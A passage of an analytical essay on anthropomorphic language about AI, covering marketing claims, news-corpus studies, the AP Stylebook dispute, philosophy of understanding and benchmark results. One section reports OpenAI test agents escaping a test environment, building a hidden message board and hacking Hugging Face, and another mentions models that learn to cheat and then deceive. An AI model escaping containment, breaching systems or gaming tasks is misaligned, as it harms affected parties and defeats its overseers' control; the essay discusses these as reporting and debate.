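IBM was slow to adopt the vocabulary it later used in its advertising. By McCarthy's account, the company tolerated AI research in the 1950s, then opposed it from 1959 until about 1983. In 2011, its question-answering system Watson beat two former champions on the television quiz show *Jeopardy!*. IBM then gave the Watson name to a range of business products, which it sold as "cognitive computing" and described as able to understand, reason and learn. In a 2015 television advertisement, Watson tells Bob Dylan that it has read all his lyrics and that his main themes are that time passes and love fades.

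Customers bought many different things under that name, including tools for searching documents and building customer-service chatbots. The best-known failure was at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, which hired IBM to help build a system that would advise doctors on cancer treatment. Auditors for the University of Texas found that the hospital had spent about $62 million on the project before putting it on hold in 2016, and doctors had not begun using the system to treat patients. The auditors examined how the hospital bought and managed the system and did not judge the science behind it, so we can't tell from their findings whether a less human-sounding pitch would have led to a different decision.

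Watson illustrates Bender's broader argument that a single label for unrelated technologies lets sellers use the impressive ones to make the others more credible. Winning a quiz show and recommending chemotherapy require different data and different tests. But because IBM called both products Watson, a hospital could easily have taken the quiz show win as a sign that IBM was close to a system that could recommend chemotherapy.

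### Counting verbs in the news

Jo Mackiewicz and Jeanine Aune, who teach English at Iowa State University, and two colleagues searched News on the Web, a database of more than 20 billion words of news from 20 countries. They searched for "AI" or "ChatGPT" paired with mental verbs such as "learns", "means" and "understands". They found "needs" with "AI" 661 times and "knows" with "ChatGPT" only 32 times. Mackiewicz and Aune had expected to find news writers humanising AI everywhere, and Aune called the result "the exact opposite of what I was expecting" in an interview for *Iowa State University researchers dive into language that humanizes AI systems* (Draisey, 2026).

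Mackiewicz and Aune also read the pairings in context and judged that many did not treat AI as a person. A journalist who writes that AI needs a lot of data probably means "needs" as in "the car needs petrol". Mackiewicz says that human-like wording "exists on a spectrum", and that strict lists of allowed and forbidden words are therefore flawed. "Learns" might suggest a pupil to one reader and a statistical procedure to another.

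Shardlow, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Supervised Approaches to the Detection of Anthropomorphic Language*, seem to have found the opposite. They collected 49 articles from BBC News, the *New York Times* and the technology site *The Register* in May and June 2023, and found human-like descriptions of AI in 43 of them, or 88%. Two student annotators read each article, and an academic settled disagreements. They sorted every sentence that made a claim into one of three groups:

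| Wording | Example | News sentences | Research abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not human-like | "We trained the model" | 75.5% | 77.3% |
| Ambiguous | "The model learnt" | 17.2% | 19.8% |
| Explicit | "The model understands" | 7.3% | 2.9% |

The two studies' findings are closer than their headline results suggest. An average article in the smaller study had about 15 sentences that contained claims. Roughly four of them used human-like wording, and only one did so explicitly. How common the wording appears depends on the unit counted, since it occurs in nearly every article but only a minority of sentences.

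They also counted different things. A search for "AI" and "ChatGPT" misses sentences about "the chatbot", "the agents" or "Claude". It would also have missed a sentence that Shardlow and colleagues quote from a news report, in which "the system lied" about being a robot. But their categories are very broad. They class "the model predicted" as ambiguous, so a journalist who wrote that a chatbot only predicts text might be adding to their total.

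Journalists did not invent this vocabulary, which researchers use too. Shardlow and colleagues also examined about 600 abstracts from a 2022 conference on language technology and found some human-like wording in 64% of them. (Their paper's summary gives 74%, which doesn't match their counts.) Ibrahim and Cheng (2026), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that human-like terms were common and increasingly so, which means a reporter would have trouble quoting scientists without repeating such terms.

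### Three "civilizations" at OpenAI

The argument became much more intense in the summer of 2026. OpenAI had been testing agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a task over many steps. Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* (2026), written for business readers, reported that in July 1,200 of these agents broke out of a test environment and built a secret message board, and that some of them hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two non-profit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a report based on 70,000 of the agents' messages.

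On 29 August, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel retold the story in "plain English". In his version, three secret civilizations of agents rose and fell at OpenAI, and two of the most important agents became Philip and Alexander. The Korea Times' *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (2026) pointed out that neither OpenAI's report nor the one by METR and Redwood mentions "civilizations".

The neuroscientist Anil Seth called Patel's account "dangerously misleading". Marcus (2026), *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, reprints the main part of his criticism. Seth objected to writing that agents "became giddy with excitement", "desperately wanted" things and "died trying", because agents are software and do not feel, want or die. He argued that such language distracts from OpenAI's lax security, makes it harder to understand why the agents acted as they did, and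 encourages people to demand rights for software.

Patel replied that human terms were "entirely natural and appropriate" for what the agents had done (Wright, 2026, *Podcaster's Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate*). More than a thousand agents had formed a hidden channel, organised themselves and pursued shared goals. Patel would call an alien species that did this a civilization, and saw no value in avoiding words like "intention" for behaviour that is "impossible to make sense of without these concepts".

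The claims in Seth's examples differ, though, and some are easier to defend than others. "Giddy with excitement" attributes an experience to the agents. Messages in capital letters are poor evidence of one, since a model trained on human writing can produce excited-sounding text whether or not it feels excited. "Assumed" can mean only that an agent acted as though something were true without checking it, which investigators can look for in the records. Patel also noted that the agents called themselves a "collective", but a model's words for itself are weak evidence for the same reason as its capital letters.

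Seth's own comparison, of agents carrying out their code to water running down a slope, has problems too. A language model's behaviour depends on parameters set in training as well as on code, and nobody could have predicted the break-in by reading the code. Seth's comparison is no more helpful than the one to civilizations for understanding why the agents did what they did.

The investor Jared Kubin, whom Marcus also quotes, said more drily that OpenAI had let thousands of copies of the model read and write files in a shared folder, and that the agents had written text files there. This description makes the engineers' mistake easier to see than Patel's story does, because it identifies the permission they should not have given. But it leaves out the files' contents, which matter even though the files are only text.

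Several critics thought that Patel's wording shifted blame away from OpenAI. The economist Christian Catalini wrote that "the model did not want to escape", and that the real cause was a race in which security slows companies down. Petersen's eye-tracking study gives this concern some support. Still, we can describe what a model wanted and also blame the company, just as we can say that a dog wanted to bite a visitor and blame the owner who left the gate open.

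People at the same AI company sometimes disagree about whether to describe AI in human terms. In *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI*, Hurley (2026) did not find employees defending such language and outsiders attacking it, as we might expect if it were mainly a sales technique. At Google DeepMind, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh asked safety researchers to drop loaded terms such as "self-sacrificing", while another philosopher, Henry Shevlin, warned that people who think of these systems as mere tools will underestimate them. At OpenAI, the chief executive, Sam Altman, said the technology is a tool, while a researcher known as Roon argued that picturing "guys living in computers" would prepare people better for the future. Hurley thought Anthropic's researchers were more united in favour of human terms. These examples come from a small collection of social media posts, so they don't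 show what most employees think.

### The Stylebook and its critics

In August 2026, a user of the social network Bluesky asked the Associated Press, whose stylebook many American newsrooms follow, to ban "hallucinate" as a word for AI mistakes. PetaPixel's *AP Stylebook Was Asked to Ban 'Hallucinate' When Referring to AI Mistakes* (2026) quotes the complaint that the term is "inaccurate" and "industry-friendly". Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, argues more fully that because a person who hallucinates usually perceives the world correctly, the word makes errors sound like brief lapses in a system that otherwise perceives the truth. Sinha says that a language model performs "the exact same operation" whether its answer is true or false. Sinha is right about the output procedure but may be wrong about what happens inside the network, as Haiku's separate features for familiar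 and unfamiliar names suggest.

On 23 September, the AP Stylebook posted a reminder on X: "Artificial intelligence systems do not think, feel, want or understand." It told writers to avoid language that gives such systems human characteristics. Landymore (2026), in *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown*, sides with the AP and collects some of the angry replies. Alan Rozenshtein, who works at Anthropic, doubted that a style book should make "such confident metaphysical pronouncements". Shevlin noted that an AP film review had described the robot Optimus Prime as mourning and loving, and said that people often use such words without meaning them literally. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that AI systems "*clearly* think and understand". Ball added that any definition of thinking must be a bad one if it excludes a system able to solve Millennium Problems, which are some of the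 most famous open questions in mathematics.

Ball's argument is persuasive against part of the AP's sentence. Solving a hard mathematical problem is good evidence of thinking, if thinking means working things out. It is not evidence of feeling, which the AP listed alongside thinking as though a single fact settled both. Shevlin's example is less persuasive. People who watch a *Transformers* film know that its robots are fictional, but someone who reads that a chatbot understands its users may well wonder whether it really does.

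The AP could have given the same advice without taking a position on machine minds. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'* (2026) defends the warning and quotes the AP's more practical guidance to explain what a system does, how well it does it, who built it and whom it could affect. Reporters can follow that guidance whatever they believe about thinking. The column's author, Anika Collier Navaroli, compares the OpenAI agents to a young relative who worked out a hotel's Wi-Fi password to play a game. Her point is that nobody would say the child had "escaped containment". But she also describes the child as having "a ton of motivation", the kind of thing the AP tells reporters not to attribute to an AI system.

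Leif Weatherby brought the argument to the *New York Times* on 1 October in *These Things Are Computers. Stop Talking About Them Like They're Human* (Weatherby, 2026). Weatherby accepts that some human-like language is harmless, since people can say that their dog loves them, or address a chatbot as "you", without being confused. The article instead criticizes AI research itself, citing researchers at Anthropic who had compared their models to Edmund in *King Lear*, who hears himself called base and decides to live up to it. The researchers believed that a model that learns to "cheat" at one kind of task may come to see itself as a wrongdoer and behave badly elsewhere. Weatherby thinks this way of talking has spread from laboratories to headlines and policy, and has fed a panic about AI getting out of control.

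McDermott's test can be applied here too, by replacing "cheating" with G0034. The researchers could still check whether training a model to do G0034 on programming tasks makes it more likely to deceive people on other tasks, and the answer would matter to anyone using the model. The comparison with Edmund goes further because it explains the behavior by giving the model a view of itself. That explanation needs separate evidence, and Weatherby is right to be wary of using Shakespeare to provide it.

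Critics such as Weatherby fear that human-like words make AI seem frightening, while Bender worries that they make it easier to sell. The same words could do both, since a system that seems able to scheme may also seem able to do a lawyer's job. But a frightening headline doesn't necessarily help sales, because it could also drive away customers who don't want a system that schemes.

### "Super intelligence"

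The US government changed its name for AI in the same few weeks. At the United Nations in September, President Trump argued for replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" and told world leaders that whoever wins it "wins". On 29 September, an executive order directed federal agencies to use the new term. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order did not change the legal definition of AI.

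Researchers had mostly used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far better than people at almost everything. The administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI, including software that filters spam or transcribes meetings. Agencies must now use the term for any such software they buy, however poorly it works. The day before the order, Sinha complained that the term "artificial intelligence" encourages people to judge computers against human minds. The new name also encourages them to assume that computers are already superior.

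## The claim that a model understands its user

Launch announcements are usually more informative than the name "super intelligence", which gives no information about how well a product works. When a company says that its new model understands, knows or reasons, it generally means a specific improvement that a buyer can often identify and test.

### What the announcements promise

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026) says that the model "understands what you're trying to do faster" and is "better at understanding intent". *Introducing GPT-6-Astra* made almost the same claim five months later. If the claim is true, users should at least be able to write vaguer requests and spend less time correcting the results. A buyer could test this by giving the old and new models the same 50 real requests and counting the corrections each model's results need.

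But "understands" also implies that the model will probably handle requests the buyer hasn't tried. If a new employee understands how a firm handles refunds, the manager doesn't need to test them on every kind, because they will probably cope when a customer describes the problem in an odd way. A buyer who assumes the same about GPT-5.5 may stop testing too early.

OpenAI sometimes explains what it means by "understand". In the GPT-5.5 announcement, it says early testers found the model better able to "understand the shape of a system", meaning it could tell why a program is failing, where the fix should go and what else in the code the fix would affect. An engineer can check all of these. Dan Shipper, who runs the company Every, had spent days on a fault before asking one of his best engineers to rewrite part of the system. He tried GPT-5.5 on the broken version, and it produced the same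 kind of rewrite, which GPT-5.4 didn't. This is a good test of practical understanding, although it was a single fault, and OpenAI chose which customers to quote.

In August 2025, OpenAI said that GPT-5 "knows when to respond quickly and when to think longer". According to an OpenAI article for customers, GPT-5 combined a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chose between them based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools it needed and what the user had explicitly asked for. A buyer could test this by sending in hard questions and counting how many reached the slower model. But the router chose before either model had started to answer, whereas when we say that a person knows when to think longer, we usually mean that they notice they are unsure of the answer.

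Other companies have used similar language. When Google launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote that AI had gone from reading text and images to "reading the room". Meta introduced its AI app in April 2025 as an assistant that gets to know its user's preferences. Anthropic said in September 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed "substantial gains in reasoning and math". According to 9to5Google, OpenAI told customers they could delegate tasks to GPT-6 Astra with "greater confidence in Astra's judgment".

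Companies can also make large claims without words like "understands". Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 along with Providing Mythos 5* quotes a launch text that calls the model "state-of-the-art on nearly all tested benchmarks" and says that its lead over Anthropic's other models grows as tasks get longer and more complex. Anyone can compare the scores, but a model can beat all its rivals and still fail often, so a buyer still can't judge from this wording how far to rely on the model.

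### Sorting the words

Inie, Zukerman and Bender published a classification of wording that likens AI systems to humans in the journal *First Monday* in February 2026. Glessmer (2026) lists its eight categories in *Currently reading Inie et al. (2026)*. One covers wording that treats the system as a thinker, or "cognizer", and another covers products of thinking, such as skills. The other six are emotion, communication, agency, comparisons with human roles, names and pronouns, and biological metaphors.

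An earlier paper from the same group, *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024), explains how to decide whether a verb belongs on the list. It uses FrameNet, a database of the roles that go with English words. "Understand" has a role for whoever does the understanding, so a sentence that puts a computer in that role attributes thought to it. The categories overlap, since saying that a computer "decides" presents it as both a thinker and an agent.

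| Launch wording | Category | What a buyer could check | What the wording adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 "understands what you're trying to do faster" | Cognizer | How many corrections users have to make | It will cope with requests nobody has tried |
| GPT-5 "knows when to respond quickly" | Cognizer | Whether hard questions reach the slower model | It notices when it is unsure |
| Gemini 3 and "reading the room" | Cognizer | Whether shorter requests work as well | It senses what people feel |
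| Meta AI gets to know its user's preferences | Cognizer | Whether replies match the preferences it has stored | It is acquainted with the user |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5's "gains in reasoning" | Product of cognition | Scores on new problems | It reaches answers by following an argument |
| GPT-6 Astra's "judgment" | Product of cognition | How often it acts without permission | It weighs consequences as a careful employee would |

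The GPT-5.5 announcement also compares the model to a "research partner" and a "co-scientist", which are human roles, and uses a biological metaphor when it describes the model "seeing what's on screen".

The classification shows which human trait a phrase attributes to a system, but not whether the phrase is false. *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (Bender and Inie, 2026) recommends describing what people use a system to do. Following that advice, OpenAI could have written that users of GPT-5.5 "get what they want with fewer corrections". This is just as easy to read, and it is the part of the claim that a buyer can check.

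Some of their other replacements work less well. They suggest "undesirable output" for "hallucination", but that phrase covers rude remarks as well as invented facts, and a hospital choosing software would want to know which to expect. For "AI agent" they propose "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator", partly because its acronym is unpleasant, but "unverified" would be wrong for any agent that someone had verified.

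### How "reasoning" came to have two meanings

Polysemy is when one word has several related meanings. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) accuses the AI field of using words that have both a narrow technical sense and a broad everyday one, so that the everyday sense persuades an audience and the technical sense is available as a defence. The paper calls this practice "glosslighting", a blend of "glossary" and "gaslight".

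LaCroix and colleagues give "reasoning" as one example. In everyday speech, someone who reasons works out what follows from what they know. In 2022, researchers at Google described "chain of thought", a technique in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. They left open whether the network was "actually 'reasoning'", but their paper's title said that the technique "Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models". Later technical reports, including those for OpenAI's GPT-4 and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, said that chain of thought improved "reasoning capabilities", which LaCroix and colleagues take to mean scores on standard tests. By December 2025, Google Cloud was telling businesses that AI agents "show reasoning, planning, and memory".

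A business customer will probably read that last phrase in its everyday sense. If a critic objects that software can't reason, the company can reply that it meant only the intermediate steps and the test scores.

The technical sense is more substantial than LaCroix and colleagues suggest when they describe these steps as "verbose, intermediate text". The extra text does something useful, whether or not we call it reasoning. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) ran Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on simple mathematical and rule-following questions with different amounts of this text. The model met a strict standard of consistency on 97.5% of the question groups at the high setting and 55.1% at the low setting.

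### Strategy or ordinary borrowing?

LaCroix and colleagues explain well how a reader might be misled, but their account of what makes this strategic is less convincing. They first say that strategic polysemy occurs when a speaker intends to convey distinct senses of a word. Later they say that using a word can be strategic even if the speaker sincerely means only one sense, as long as the confusion is foreseeable and the field rewards it with attention and investment. They compare this to someone who repeats a political dogwhistle without knowing its coded meaning.

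If intent isn't required, the ordinary borrowing of everyday words could explain much of the same pattern. Physicists gave narrow senses to "force" and "work", and engineers did the same with "memory", without anyone suspecting an intent to mislead. Downes (2026), a Canadian blogger, points out that we talk about pets, appliances and the weather in human terms, and asks whether we are really fooled or "just using a vocabulary that's familiar and easy". *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (2025) cites research on news websites that similarly distinguishes "anthropomorphism of convenience" from a genuine belief that the technology can think and feel.

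LaCroix and colleagues accept that sciences often start from everyday words. They reply that AI researchers used to talk mainly to one another, whereas companies now use the same words in public, knowing that people will misread them. They hold the companies responsible for the result, even if the companies add a footnote. That seems fair, but it is an accusation of negligence, and the word "strategic" suggests something worse.

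A company with a strategy should advertise the everyday sense and fall back on the technical one when someone objects, while a company that had merely borrowed a word should mean the same thing both times. LaCroix and colleagues argue that speakers can retreat in this way, but don't give a clear case of a company doing it. The chain-of-thought researchers put their caveat in the original paper, before anyone had challenged them. When the Associated Press told journalists that AI systems don't think or understand, OpenAI's Dean Ball insisted that they clearly do. Ball was one employee posting on social media, but he defended the everyday sense when a company with a strategy would be expected to fall back on the technical one.

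LaCroix and colleagues also offer "literal" translations of common AI terms, but these have problems too. They translate "hallucination" as output that diverges from the training distribution, but they said earlier that an invented citation is a likely sequence given that distribution. The earlier account is better, because a model that repeats a popular myth is following its training data closely. They translate "knowledge" as "statistical association or memorised text", which assumes a particular account of what happens inside the network.

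### The room and the octopus

If Ball is right that models understand in the ordinary sense, companies don't need to back away from saying so. Long before anyone built a chatbot on a language model, philosophers were arguing about whether a computer could understand in that sense.

In "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980), John Searle imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. Searle follows the rules to match the symbols by shape and passes out answers as good as a native speaker's, without understanding a word of Chinese. A computer running a program also handles symbols purely by their form. Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding, however good its answers are.

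Searle's Chinese room argument bears on whether an advertisement is literally true when it says a model understands its user. It gives no reason to expect the product to fail, because Searle stipulated that the room's answers were perfect.

In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published a thought experiment. Bender (2024) recalls in *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"* that they were reacting to widespread claims that language models understand language. In the thought experiment, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on land, but it learns which messages tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of the islanders.

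The octopus can manage small talk. When the remaining islander describes a catapult for throwing coconuts, it can send back something like "Cool idea", and the islander will supply the meaning. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) calls this tendency to perceive a mind behind fluent text "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. But when a bear attacks and the islander asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has no idea what bears or sticks are. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn what the language means.

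Today's chatbots can give sensible advice about bears, which shows that failing in an emergency isn't a reliable sign of having learned from form alone. This doesn't refute Bender and Koller's conclusion about meaning, because chatbots are trained on far more writing about bears than the octopus could find in two people's messages.

### What the replies reject

A common reply to Searle is that the man in the room is only one component. The whole system of man, rulebook and symbols might understand Chinese even if he doesn't, just as a person understands English although no single brain cell does. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, he argued, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

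Other critics reject Searle's assumption that a system could perform perfectly without understanding. They hold that understanding something means having a set of abilities. A cook who understands a recipe can follow it, explain it, adapt it when the butter runs out and notice a misprint in the quantities. It would be odd to say that a cook who can do all this might still not understand the recipe. If this view is right, understanding comes in degrees, and a model could understand Python well and jokes badly. Searle's defenders think these abilities are only evidence of understanding, not understanding itself.

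Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" also requires no hidden inner ingredient. Taking the stance means predicting what something will do by treating it as having beliefs and goals. The easiest way to predict a chess computer's next move, for example, is to assume that it wants to win and knows the rules. Dennett thought that if such predictions work reliably and in detail, there is no further question about whether the system *really* has beliefs. Searle disagreed, because he thought a chess program only behaves as if it wanted to win. Dennett's view gives a buyer a usable standard, by which an assistant does badly if it often surprises someone who treats it as understanding the job.

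A different reply challenges Bender and Koller's premise that form alone gives a learner no access to what the words are about. In a 2023 study, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They found that its internal activity tracked which pieces were on which squares, although it had never been given a board. When they altered that activity, the network's predictions changed to match the board that the altered activity represented. The "Texas" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku are similar evidence from a commercial model. Because the world shaped the text, a learner can apparently recover some of the world's structure from it.

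Bender and Koller could answer that a pattern that matches a board is still not *about* the board. There is also evidence that such internal models can be poor even when the predictions are excellent. Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on directions from New York taxi rides. It gave valid turns almost every time, but the street map implied by its predictions contained streets that don't exist. When the researchers closed 1% of the real streets, its accuracy fell to about two-thirds, whereas a driver who understood the city would have found another route.

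Bender and Koller's premise also applies to fewer products than it did in 2020, because companies now train models on images, human ratings and the results of running code as well as text.

### Definitions without use

The taxi study suggests a practical test for understanding, which is whether success in one form carries over to another. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Marina Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues tried this with 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. They asked seven models to define each concept and then use it by recognising examples, writing new ones and editing existing ones.

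The models gave correct definitions 94% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed about 40% of the time when they had to write or edit an example. They scored 0.55 at recognising examples, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than guessing. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that the word didn't rhyme.

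Mancoridis and colleagues named this pattern after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin is supposed to have built to impress Catherine the Great. Their main point is that we learn much less from a few exam questions about a model than about a student if models go wrong in ways that people don't. A few questions are enough for a student because people misunderstand things in familiar ways. For example, somebody who can define a rhyme scheme can nearly always recognise one.

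GPT-4o and the other models in the study are now old, so the 40% figure is no guide to current products, but the point about exams is less dated.

### Easy questions, asked again

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models, most of them from the second half of 2026, on 544 questions that are easy for people. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and has to say how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in 136 families of four that share a task but differ in their details. They gave each question to each model six times.

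An ordinary benchmark measures how often a single answer is right. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would get all four questions in a family right four times each. Suppose a model answers three of the questions correctly every time but gets the fourth wrong once in six attempts. Its single-try accuracy for the family is 23 out of 24, or 96%. If we pick four of the six attempts at the fourth question at random, the chance that all four are correct is one third, so the model's consistency score is 33%.

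| Model | Right on one try | Right on all 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The five best models scored between 96% and 98% on one try but averaged 86% on the stricter measure. On average across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong, and half from questions it sometimes got right. Asking again would help only with the questions it sometimes got right.

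These figures don't show that people understand the questions better. Human volunteers, who answered only the original question in each family, were right 91% of the time, which is below the best models. The researchers had also thrown out every question that fewer than three of four volunteers could answer. No volunteer was asked to answer 16 times, but with an independent 9% chance of a slip each time, they would get all 16 right only about 22% of the time. To make the set difficult for models, the researchers also kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed.

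About 73% of the wrong answers came from misperceiving an image, which has little to do with understanding the user. Someone who miscounts the mugs in a picture has still understood the question. These errors are more relevant to OpenAI's phrase "seeing what's on screen". In another 8% of the wrong answers, a model accepted a false premise or gave the answer to the familiar version of a puzzle when the question had changed a detail. These errors bear most directly on understanding, and they made up less than 1% of all the answers that the 18 models gave.

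When one of the 12 best models failed in a family, it usually failed just one question and got the other three right every time, whereas we expect a student who doesn't grasp a concept to fail most questions about it. Different models also tended to fail the same question, so the failures weren't random slips. In one family about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models got the same variant wrong, and nearly all of them got the others right.

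People and models also had difficulty with different tasks. Volunteers did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, while models did badly at counting objects, which people find easy. Kelly and colleagues' results give some support to the Potemkin study's warning about exams. A buyer who sees a model solve a hard logic problem can't assume that it can count mugs, as a manager safely could with a new employee.

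### A claim without a failure rate

Telling a buyer that a model "understands intent" doesn't tell them how often it gets the intent wrong, and neither do comparisons with other models. OpenAI's page for businesses says that in the company's hardest tests of computer use, GPT-6 Astra produced unintended outcomes 89% less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. These outcomes included exposing confidential information and deleting data. If Sol went wrong in 40% of the tests, Astra went wrong in 4.4%. If Sol went wrong in 1%, Astra went wrong in about 0.1%. The page gives neither model's rate. It also says that Astra went wrong 74.7% less often than Claude Fable 5.1, which implies that Fable's rate was about 43% of Sol's, but we can't work out either rate from that.

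Announcements do contain success rates, but often some distance from the sentences about understanding. OpenAI says that users can "trust" GPT-5.5 to carry a messy task through to the end, and further down reports a score of 78.7% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating a computer unaided, which means it failed about one task in five. But OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.5 "understands the intent of the task better" than earlier models appears next to its score of 98.0% on a test of customer service for a telephone company.

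A score of 98% is far more useful to a telephone company than the word "understands", but another language model, GPT-4.1, played the customers, and real customers may be less coherent. The company also can't tell from the score how the failures are distributed. If every call has a 2% chance of going wrong, a customer who rings back will almost certainly get help, but ringing back won't help if calls from the same 2% of customers go wrong every time, perhaps because they all have an unusual contract.

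The harm a failure does depends on whether anyone checks the work. The woman who asked for a condolence letter will read it before she sends it, so she can tolerate a model that occasionally misses the point. A company that used the same model to send 10,000 letters automatically, at the same 98% success rate, would send 200 bad ones.

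## The claim that a model has new ideas

Companies that sell AI tools to writers, designers and scientists promise creativity as well as understanding. Their advertising often leaves it unclear whether the product or the customer is supposed to be creative.

### Magic, muses and copilots

In *Unveiling Hype Patterns in AI Advertising*, Zhu, Yao and Lupetti (2026) analysed 53 promotional videos released between August 2022 and July 2024. The videos covered 29 products for creative work, including chatbots, image and video generators, design software and two coding tools. They generally picked launch videos, trailers and introductions from each company's YouTube channel, guided by view counts, and left out tutorials and influencers' advertisements.

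Zhu split the videos into 248 segments and labelled what each one contained, such as a claim, a demonstration or a metaphor. Zhu then drew up 67 codes from 20 of the videos, the team merged them into a shorter list, and Zhu applied that list to the remaining videos. The team then discussed each code and sorted it under "hype" or "responsible communication". Most videos contained both.

| What the company did in the video | Group | Videos (of 53) |
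|---|---|---|
| Made AI seem magical, inflated its results or left out its risks | Hype | 50 |
| Offered to open skilled work to everyone or free people from dull tasks | Hype | 23 |
| Made the information easy to follow | Responsible | 18 |
| Disclosed technical detail | Responsible | 17 |
| Showed unaltered results or the real interface, or stated limits on use | Responsible | 17 |
| Presented AI as the start of a revolutionary future | Hype | 16 |
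| Gave AI human traits | Hype | 15 |
| Overstated what AI adds to a product | Hype | 11 |
| Concentrated on what the product does | Responsible | 11 |
| Played on the fear of falling behind | Hype | 8 |

The category is very wide, so the figure of 50 is less damning than it sounds. A company can fall into it by saying nothing about risks or compliance with regulations, and only 8 of the videos included any compliance or safety statement. Zhu and colleagues say this shortage is why the pattern is so common. A short film about a drawing tool can therefore count as "mystifying" AI even if it never mentions magic. Some companies did use the word, including one that offered "magic video" and "magic design".

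Only 15 videos portrayed AI as human-like, even though a word like "assistant", "copilot" or "muse" was enough to qualify. More companies promised to improve the customer's own abilities. Several offered "infinite and unprecedented creativity", and one told viewers that everyone has creative potential. Another showed a small humanoid robot helping office workers meet a deadline, and said its product "helps break through creative blocks to make amazing, original content". The company promised that the content contained no plagiarism, and acknowledged that it had trained the system on material from the internet.

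The sample consists of popular English-language videos, mostly for Western products, and ends before the current generation of models. Three later announcements follow a similar pattern. When Google launched Flow, a filmmaking tool, in May 2025, it described creation as feeling "effortless" but still treated the customer as the filmmaker. OpenAI called GPT-5 a "writing collaborator", but the customer likewise supplied the rough ideas. OpenAI went further in 2026 when it compared GPT-5.5 to a "co-scientist", which implies that the model contributes ideas of its own.

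Testing Google's promise requires comparing what people make with and without the tool. To test OpenAI's comparison of the model to a scientist, researchers need to compare the ideas it produces on its own with those of scientists. Researchers have tried both tests, but they first had to decide what to count as creative.

### Spilled paint

Psychologists usually define creativity as novelty plus value. This rules out a string of random letters, which has no value, and the multiplication table, which isn't new. The philosopher Margaret Boden added that a creative idea must be surprising, and she distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new to everyone. If a chatbot's condolence letter compares a house in mourning to a silent hive, the comparison may be new to the person who asked for it, even if beekeepers' families have read it for centuries.

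This definition ignores how a thing came about, and many philosophers find that unacceptable. Berys Gaut imagines someone who walks through a studio and knocks over some paints, which spill onto a canvas and happen to make a beautiful and original picture. Gaut says this person wasn't creative, because the picture was luck. He and others conclude that creativity requires intention, by which they generally mean consciously aiming at a goal. If they are right and language models have no conscious goals, then a model isn't creative, whatever it produces.

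Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026), in *Creativity Reconsidered*, want to drop this requirement. They accept that current AI has no conscious intentions. They also agree with Gaut about the paint, but they think the reason is that the visitor to the studio lacks an *ability*. When we call someone creative, we infer that they could produce new and valuable things again, and not by chance. Intention matters because it is good evidence of this ability, since someone who announces a plan and then carries it out probably didn't succeed by luck.

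Other evidence can also support calling something creative, such as a record of repeated success or the way it adapts when it meets an obstacle. Pearson and colleagues say that if a sealed box kept producing masterpieces, we would call it creative without knowing anything about its intentions. The obvious counterexample is an artist with only one great work, such as Emily Brontë. Pearson and colleagues reply that writing *Wuthering Heights* took planning and countless smaller creative feats, so we can be confident that Brontë could have written another good novel.

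Their argument from ordinary usage is weak. They think a theory of creativity should fit the way people use the word, and they show that the phrase "creative AI" has become far more common in books since about 2017, with a recent rise in the news as well. They concede that some writers who use the phrase may be denying that AI is creative. A bigger problem is that "creative AI" often means AI for creative work, just as "creative software" means programs like Photoshop. They also call for research into how the promotion of AI is changing the language of creativity, but if advertisers taught people to call AI creative, that usage isn't evidence that AI is creative.

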